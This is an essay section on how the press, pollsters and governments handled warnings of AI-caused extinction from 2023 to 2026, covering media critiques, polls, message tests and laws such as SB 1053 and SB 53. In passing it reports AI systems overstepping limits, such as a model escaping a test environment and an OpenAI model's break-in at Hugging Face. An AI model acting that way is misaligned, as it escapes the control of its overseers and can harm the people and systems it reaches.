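None of these studies covers September 2026, when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a wave of alarmed coverage. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026), the media columnist Hugh Linehan wrote that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". Bode (2026) accused the press, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Any reporter who wrote that had misunderstood the warning, since the argument that AI could cause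 extinction doesn't require a machine to be conscious.

Other critics objected to journalists' choice of authorities. Ball complained that they had shown little interest in where the claims came from and assumed that the technology's makers must know best. His example was a BBC *Newsnight* interview in which Hinton told the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. She answered, "Wow. Oh my god," rather than asking how anyone arrives at such a number.

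Emily Bender, the linguist whose work the pause letter cited against her wishes, lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) calls people who promote AI and people who fear it "two sides of the same coin". It says both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful. If so, a reporter who balances a hopeful executive with a frightened one is still quoting two people who agree on the most doubtful point.

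That is a useful caution for reporters, but it misdescribes some of the people who warn of extinction. Those who campaign to prohibit superintelligence plainly don't think it inevitable. Journalists also have more than these two stories to choose from. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites earlier research that identified four narratives in AI news: existential risk, enthusiasm for acceleration, immediate harm to society, and a balance of different risks.

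News coverage of AI relied on a few voices even before ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of three decades of American and British coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Women made up 6% of the experts, and the coverage favoured experts from industry over academics. Reported statements and references to leaders became even more common after ChatGPT's launch.

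News routines probably explain part of this. A resignation happens on a particular day and gives a reporter a named person with a relevant job. It is harder to write a headline about a linguist whose view has not changed since last year, even if her reasons are good.

The best reply to Bender and Ball is that few outsiders can see the most advanced systems. Companies test models for months before releasing them, and they decide what to disclose. Even METR had to leave much of its best evidence out of its published assessment of Anthropic. A reporter who ignored employees would lose one of the few ways to learn what the companies know.

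But access to a system makes someone an authority only on that system. An employee can credibly report that a model escaped from a test environment. A grid engineer would know more about whether such a model could shut down a country's electricity, because that depends largely on how the grid works. Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists is an example, since he knew neural networks much better than he knew radiologists' work.

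Consulting more people would not necessarily make the coverage calmer. Journalists could quote the mostly academic researchers in the survey Alexander cites instead of company staff and still report the same fear. They would gain more by asking each source what the forecast is based on and which parts of it fall outside that person's field.

### Who pays for AI journalism?

Some critics think donors have biased the coverage towards alarm. They mainly criticize the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit launched in 2022 that pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms for several months. Its fellows have worked at Bloomberg, *Time*, The Verge and NBC News, among others. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, puts the center's funding at about $26 million. Coefficient Giving supplied 89% of it, Jaan Tallinn 8% and the Future of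 Life Institute about 1%.

In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had issued legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story, also helped to fund Tarbell. NBC quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI's complaint was about who had paid the reporter rather than the reporting itself, but it was fair, and readers should have been told about the funding from the start.

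Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the center keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work and never directs coverage. Crosson accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it, and an executive at one partner outlet thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Coefficient Giving said it had no part in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said the fellows work under the outlets' own editors.

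The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* is hostile to the fellowship but accepts part of this defence, acknowledging that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as an outlet's other work. It objects that the money gives one subject an advantage. NBC announced major layoffs a month after taking on a fellow whose salary somebody else was paying. Tani credits the fellows with scoops, including some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters from an organisation with a point of view.

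An editorial firewall can stop a donor from changing a story but not from influencing which subjects get reporters, and that influence may matter more at a time of layoffs. Paying for an AI reporter is a way of setting the agenda even if the reporter is fair. The charge that fellows slant their stories is a separate one. Comparing their articles with those of colleagues on the same beat would test it better than a list of donors does.

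Tarbell is very unlikely to have caused the jump in warnings after ChatGPT's launch, which was already visible by May 2023. The center had only seven fellows in its 2024 class and 16 in the next. Its influence could grow, however. In October 2026, Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that the center would spend $10 million by the end of 2027. The money will go to newsrooms, media ventures and series about AI, according to Roush's *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (2026). Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that the first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR. NPR is to receive another $250,000 separately.

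AI companies also fund newsrooms. OpenAI and Microsoft backed a $10 million programme for local newspapers, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). The year before, OpenAI announced a $5 million partnership that later funded 13 non-profit newsrooms, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches 10 million AI news program* (2024). OpenAI also supports journalism schools, as it explains in *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms*.

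Most of this money pays for newsrooms to use AI rather than report on it. *The Seattle Times*, for example, planned to use its grant to help sell advertising. That is a less direct influence than paying a reporter's salary, but a newspaper whose advertising department relies on OpenAI's money also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Its readers have as much right to know about the grant as NBC's readers had to know about Tarbell.

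## How many people fear AI extinction, and does the fear crowd out other worries?

Polls since 2023 have put the share of Americans who fear extinction from AI between 16% and about 75%. Most of that range comes from how the question is worded. A pollster who asks whether AI *could* threaten humanity gets a far higher figure than one who asks whether it is likely to. When people have to pick from a list of possible catastrophes, most pick nuclear war.

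### Six questions, six answers

The polling firm YouGov asked the first three questions in the table. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), an item from a Miami radio station, gives the results of the first. YouGov (2023) asked a differently worded question in November 2023, and YouGov (2025) used a list. The other three questions date from 2026. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll by the firm Public First for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September.

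| Date | Question, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Could AI someday threaten the existence of the human race? | Yes: 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| November 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 18% very, 25% somewhat |
| August 2025 | Which things are most likely to cause human extinction? (Choose up to three) | 16% chose robots or AI |
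| May–June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said it was likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

The 16% figure measures how AI ranked against other threats, because respondents could choose only three. Someone who fears AI but thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are even more likely to cause human extinction would have had no choice left for AI. Nuclear war came first with 55%, and AI came fifth, behind asteroids. The highest figures all come from questions that use the word "could", and a person who thinks the chance is tiny can still agree that AI could threaten humanity.

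YouGov's November 2023 question is harder to interpret because it asks how concerned people are about a "possibility". The answers therefore reflect both how likely people think extinction is and how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand may be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely may give it little thought.

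The 27% in The Argument's poll comes closest to measuring how likely people think extinction is. The results of Politico's poll look bleaker. If its respondents meant what they said, one in six Americans is more pessimistic than Hinton, whose estimate goes no higher than 50%, though some of them may have been thinking of the very distant future.

### Has the fear grown?

Concern about AI ending the human race hardly changed between late 2023 and mid-2025 in YouGov's polls, which repeated the same question. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 43% in November 2023. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% again in June. The June poll had a margin of error of about four points, so the rise since March was barely larger than chance could produce. Our World in Data points out that long-run, comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare.

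By September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity had split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. President Trump's dismissal of the warnings may have kept conservatives' concern from rising too, but the figures can't show that, or whether liberals changed their minds gradually or all at once.

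The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The gap was wider when a poll for *The Economist* asked how serious AI's risks were in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called them very serious, against 29% of Republicans.

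Several pollsters questioned Americans in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. Quinnipiac's 73% is weak evidence of a jump from YouGov's 43%, because Quinnipiac asked only whether AI could cause human extinction. About three-quarters of both Republicans and Democrats had already agreed with a similar statement in August 2023.

Broader attitudes also changed little that month. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, in a poll with a three-point margin of error. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Unease about AI had been growing for longer. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would have a negative effect on society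 rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. By June 2026, three months before the resignation, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those asked, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. This suggests that the standard extinction warning, in which AI escapes human control, describes the main fear of only about a third of Americans. The 52% don't necessarily dismiss extinction, because misuse could be catastrophic too. Many people hold both fears. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

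The public is less cynical about the people giving the warnings than many commentators are. About half of the respondents in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Yet 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the same leaders. These answers are compatible, since people can believe that an executive sincerely fears AI and still not trust that executive to manage it.

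### Outside the United States

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use the results in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, while 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships between people. The paper also cites several polls, including an international one by the British government in 2023, in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. It found no strong evidence that this share was growing.

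All five countries are fairly rich democracies, so the survey provides no evidence about opinion in India or China, where news coverage of AI is much more hopeful. British opinion may have changed since. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same month as the American polls and the series of warnings. In the Netherlands, Dubèl and colleagues found that opinion of ChatGPT was mildly pessimistic but stable through most of 2023.

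### Concern without priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Even among those who thought extinction was likely, more than nine in ten did not put AI in their top two.

The phrase "Don't care" in the title of Jain's discussion is too harsh. A voter allowed two choices, with a rent increase due next month, may reasonably name the cost of living, and someone who doubts that any politician can control AI has little reason to vote on it. But the finding does show that people can easily say they are worried about AI without making it a priority. Without prompting, Seismic's respondents similarly rated AI as less of a problem than unemployment, mental health, war and climate change.

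Jain thinks priorities could change quickly if the danger stopped being theoretical, and compares AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that guaranteed a right to abortion in the United States, was unpopular before 2022, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling that year.

Most poll respondents favour slower or safer AI development. In Reuters' poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, while 73% put safe development ahead of keeping a lead over other countries. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down. Support for a complete halt is lower and depends more on the alternatives offered. When Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue.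 When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

These answers don't measure fear of extinction, because a parent worried about chatbots, someone opposed to a data centre in their town and a follower of Yudkowsky could all favour a slower pace.

### Why extinction did badly in a message test

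To find out what would make people act, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. The questions asked which message was the most compelling and which the least, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. Each person saw each message three or four times on average, so the researchers could estimate the messages' relative strength.

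Existential risk scored lowest overall. It came last or second to last in most groups, and its best result was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least with phrasing. But in focus groups, people who cared a great deal about their work seldom saw it as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

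Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more readily with things they can connect to their own lives. The researchers admit they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. Their data on Google searches are more useful. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out in May 2023, but even then were very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

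Ten months after the paper on the message test appeared, the Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction spread around the world. This is compatible with the test's results, because the two measure different things. A post spreads if some readers find it striking enough to pass on, and people who think it absurd help spread it by arguing with it. The test measured which appeals a cross-section of Americans thought would move them to act, and people can read about a resignation and discuss it without ever writing to a senator. The test also ranked messages only against one another, so a theme that came last could still persuade some people. Its statements were short and standardised, whereas the post came from someone who had given up a job at the company he was warning about.

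Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the research firm held in July and August 2026. Liberal and conservative men and women, in separate groups, turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the appeal to the three men with an account of the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, which had what the firm called a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

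This evidence is only suggestive, because focus groups are small and the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it dropped a claim that AI was making people dumber and acknowledged that the risk sounded like science fiction. Participants mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But the result fits both Jain's point about theoretical dangers and the search data, in which a real death drew more interest than any expert statement. Warnings of extinction may be more effective when campaigners can tie them to something that has already happened than when they present them purely as a forecast.

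### Do the warnings distract people from present harms?

In September 2026 Lennard called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" for companies to avoid dealing with the known harms of AI. She found the timing suspicious because the executives raised the risk just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing in both parties.

Academics had made the same charge in 2023. That June, an editorial in the journal *Nature* argued that talk of AI destroying humanity was hindering the regulation of harms it was already causing. In October, Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for showing that facial recognition systems make more errors with dark-skinned women, warned that such talk would divert money and legislators' attention. Four researchers, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, explained in the magazine *Noema* how this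 might happen. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

That argument combines a claim about people with a claim about institutions. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about AI's benefits or about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were about catastrophe and about present problems.

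The catastrophic headlines raised participants' concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation or lost jobs. This suggests that extinction warnings don't distract people from those harms. Participants remained much more worried about the present harms, whichever headlines they read. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes's conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

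The experiments are the best evidence on this question. The researchers assigned headlines at random, so differences between the groups come from the headlines and not from the kind of people who choose to read about extinction. With so many participants, the researchers would very probably have noticed a large drop in concern about present harms.

YouGov's polls also suggest that fear of extinction doesn't crowd out other worries. Between March and June 2025, concern about the end of the human race rose by six points, while the shares of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity each rose by five. In March 2026, YouGov asked about technology in general and found that 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's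 development.

The experiments made distraction less likely, though, because participants could express as much concern as they liked about every risk. When Trippenbach and colleagues made respondents choose between risks, respondents put others ahead of extinction. Choosing is closer to ordinary life, in which a person reads one article and skips another. A few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of weeks of coverage like that of September 2026. If months of alarm lead people to stop reading about biased hiring software, they may still tell pollsters that bias worries them while knowing less about it.

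### Do they distract institutions?

Institutions have to choose between concerns more often than people do. If a Senate committee has ten days for hearings on AI, a day spent on extinction can't be spent on discrimination by landlords' software, even if its members worry equally about both. Hoes and Gilardi's results can't rule out this kind of crowding out, and there is much less evidence on it.

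The count by Allaham and colleagues suggests that extinction got too little news coverage before late 2024 to have crowded out much else. No comparable count covers the autumn of 2026.

Policymakers have continued to act on AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That September, California's governor signed SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic risk. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires makers of companion chatbots to have safeguards against suicide and to protect children.

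The clearest example on the other side is the AI safety summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The government said other national and international bodies were already dealing with present harms. This division of work is reasonable if those bodies have comparable power and attention, but few of them could bring heads of government and AI executives together for two days.

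Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued, at least at first. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after that spring's warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years and renewed its support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, with $1.1 million over two years. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI in the public interest.

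These sums are small beside the $351 million that Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety and related work in 2025, so Buolamwini may be right about where most of the money goes. But that money probably wasn't diverted from work on biased algorithms. Coefficient Giving's donors came to AI through effective altruism, and if they had never worried about extinction, they would probably have spent more on malaria or pandemics. Safety work more plausibly draws away talent. A young computer scientist who wants to make AI less harmful can find far more fellowships and jobs in safety than in the study of discrimination, and can't take both.

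None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in AI of every kind grew rapidly after ChatGPT, so laws and grants on present harms might have increased even faster without them. A better test would compare how much time similar legislatures spent on issues such as AI in hiring before and after they began debating extinction. Lennard's examples will provide another test. If talk of extinction protects companies from scrutiny, opposition to data centres and classroom AI should weaken in the places where the warnings got the most attention.

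Whether fear of extinction competes with other worries also depends on which laws people have in mind. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger over chatbots and suicide will produce rules that also help prevent catastrophe, such as independent audits, testing before release and protection for whistleblowers. They concede that legislators might settle for shallower measures, such as age limits. The script that Engagious tested similarly moved from jobs, children and privacy to catastrophe, so at least some campaigners use present harms to introduce it. In the first round, participants supported the policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Testing before release might catch both a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself and a model that can help design a pathogen. It would not help people who live next to a noisy data centre, so the extinction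 debate could still compete with their concerns.

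## How did the claim reach governments from 2023 to mid-2026?

A government can deal with only a few problems at once, and it doesn't always pick the most serious ones. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon explained the choice with three "streams" that usually run separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem government should solve. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and the public mood. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens for a short time, and people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs try to get their proposals through before it closes.

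The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how interest in an issue rises and fades. At first only experts know about the problem. Then a crisis alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem until they realise what a solution would cost. Interest declines, and the issue ends up in what Downs called (as quoted by Cahn) "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

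Downs based the cycle on his impressions of environmental politics. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for it in 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came during or soon after the height of public concern. But in the five areas they could compare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. The figure is rough because their data begin only in 1933. A plausible reason for the increase is that an agency created during an alarm has staff and a budget, and doesn't close when press coverage fades. If the AI warnings follow this pattern, their most lasting effect should be the organisations created in response to them.

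### The window of 2023

By the spring of 2023 ChatGPT had made AI a political problem. On 16 May, two weeks before the extinction statement came out, Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about superhuman machine intelligence as a threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, a more familiar worry, and Altman went along with this and talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, who was also testifying, told the senators he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways.

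That December the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, devoted one of his closed forums on AI to doomsday scenarios. Sceptics took part too, including Omaar, an analyst at a technology policy think tank, whose written statement began with the fear of "God-like AI", a phrase from an essay by the British investor Ian Hogarth. The forums produced a "roadmap" in May 2024 that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation, but Congress passed no law on catastrophic risk.

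European leaders were more willing to use the word "extinction". In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). That month Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, quoted it to the United Nations General Assembly, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The speeches show that the statement had reached the top of government, but quoting it committed neither leader to anything.

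The warnings influenced the European Union's AI Act less than von der Leyen's speech might suggest. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, and most of it concerns uses such as hiring, credit and policing. The warnings probably did have some influence on the duties that legislators added during the negotiations for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. The final text mentions problems of human control among the risks, and in 2024 the Commission appointed Bengio to chair one of the groups that wrote the code of practice for those duties.

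### Who advised the British government

On 24 April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) describes a plan to build "sovereign" AI models that could rival ChatGPT and transform areas such as health care and education. The taskforce's main purpose changed within two months.

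The change began in public on 24 May, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) describes the risks they discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, who said that Sunak raised the risks himself and asked why the three men had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The extinction statement came out six days later, so either Sunak had seen it early or the two people were confusing separate conversations. By their account, he also invited the executives to a summit and persuaded each of them to let the taskforce test new models before release.

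Sunak announced the summit in June. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) connects the announcement to the extinction statement and describes policymakers as "in a state of panic". On 18 June, Sunak put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. In April, Hogarth had published the essay that alarmed Omaar's opponents, which argued that companies were racing towards a technology that might destroy the human race. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and safety research would be a key focus before the summit. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models.

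Hogarth then recruited from the circle that had been giving the warnings. Bengio and Paul Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board, along with the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Computer Weekly quotes a progress report that lists researchers with experience at the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and Russell's centre at Berkeley, as well as at DeepMind and Microsoft. The recruits also brought a ready-made proposal to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Christiano's non-profit had done this with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it, and the British government could now do the same itself.

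Matt Clifford, another technology investor on the board, helped prepare the summit as Sunak's representative. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, pointed out that DeepMind's co-founders Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017. The investment is a legitimate reason for scrutiny, but it doesn't show that Clifford changed the summit's agenda to suit them. Sunak's later paid role as a senior adviser to Anthropic raises a similar question. ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, addressed that role in a letter, *Business Appointment Application* (2025).

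The week before the summit, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become an AI Safety Institute. He said that humanity could, in the most extreme case, lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it and that he would not rush to regulate. The summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. In a joint declaration that did not mention extinction, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Ilott and Leung quote this phrase in *Our First Year* as the summit's main conclusion.

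Before the summit, critics complained that its guest list was narrow and its focus doom-laden, as Gill acknowledged in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*. Afterwards, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill counted the attendance of von der Leyen and the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, among Sunak's successes. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) was less positive, because the United States used the summit to announce its own AI safety institute. By November 2024 an international network linked ten such institutes, according to the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*.

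The British institute soon found that it had little power over the companies. It asked them for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which allow much deeper study than typing questions does. TIME reports that the companies refused and that officials privately admitted it had been a mistake to ask. The institute settled for testing models on the companies' computers, on condition that the companies kept no logs of the tests. By early 2025 it had tested 16 models, but it often kept secret both its results and whether the companies had acted on them. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said the science was too weak to rule out all risks, so the institute could find dangers but could not certify a model as safe.

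### The turn of 2024 and 2025

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would identify, assess and manage the risks of their models, as Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) recounts. Voluntary agreements went little further. The first serious attempt in the United States to make such promises binding was California's SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. By offering a ready-made law, the center became a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense.

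The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, when a smaller model used in a risky setting might be just as dangerous.

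In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Three days later he signed a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In February Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. Bareis and colleagues argue that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped to put existential risk at the centre of American policymaking, but that is hard to reconcile with his speech.

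On 14 February, three days after Vance spoke, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The headline *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) overstates the change. The government said the institute would stop working on bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The institute therefore dropped present harms, although critics of extinction warnings might have expected a retreat from "safety" to help the people who study them. It continued to study loss of control and started its alignment fund that summer. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name in June, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The summits dropped the word too, with the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026.

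This decline only partly resembles the one Downs described. Concern about the costs of regulation grew, but YouGov's steady poll results suggest that the public hadn't stopped worrying. Kingdon's account fits better, because the problem and the proposals were much the same as before, but voters had replaced the governments that cared about them.

### The partial return

In the summer of 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Campaigners who warn of extinction had opposed the ban, as had many others. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing it, was mainly worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI could copy. State attorneys general and Republican governors objected to losing their powers. The vote was a defeat for the AI companies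 that wanted the ban, but it is weak evidence of how many senators feared extinction.

A few days earlier, a former Pentagon official had given a much more direct warning to a House committee on competition with China. Beall (2025) said America was in two races, one against China for commercial and military advantage and the other of "humanity against time and our own creation". Presenting extinction alongside competition with China was a sensible way to address that committee, because many members of Congress think about AI mostly in terms of China.

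California tried again with SB 53 in September 2025. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had sought advice from a group of experts that included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The group recommended rules based on transparency, and SB 53 largely follows that advice. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits or a means of shutting a model down. That December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, after negotiating changes.

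| Measure | What it treats as catastrophic | How much of the text concerns this | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Help with weapons of mass destruction; powerful cyberattacks; models that evade human control | Part of one of eight main sections; the others cover subjects such as civil rights, jobs and privacy | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Nearly all, except a plan for public computing power | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
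| Ban on state AI laws | Nothing | None | The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| SB 53, California | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Nearly all, except a plan for public computing power | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | Nearly all | Takes effect in January 2027 |

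Nearly all of SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act concerns catastrophe, but they define it as something far smaller than extinction. In California the threshold is about fifty deaths. Legislators need a definition that a court can apply, and a company that guards against a model helping to kill fifty people is presumably also guarding against worse. But someone who thinks extinction is impossible could still support these laws because of bioweapons or cyberattacks, so passing them doesn't show that a legislature accepted the extinction claim.

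By 2026 politicians could also point to things that AI systems had done. When Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release, the British institute was the only body outside the United States with access to assess it, according to the think tank CEPA. Within a week the institute warned publicly that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. The institute, which Sunak had set up during the alarm of 2023 and which had since been renamed, was now providing other governments with evidence.

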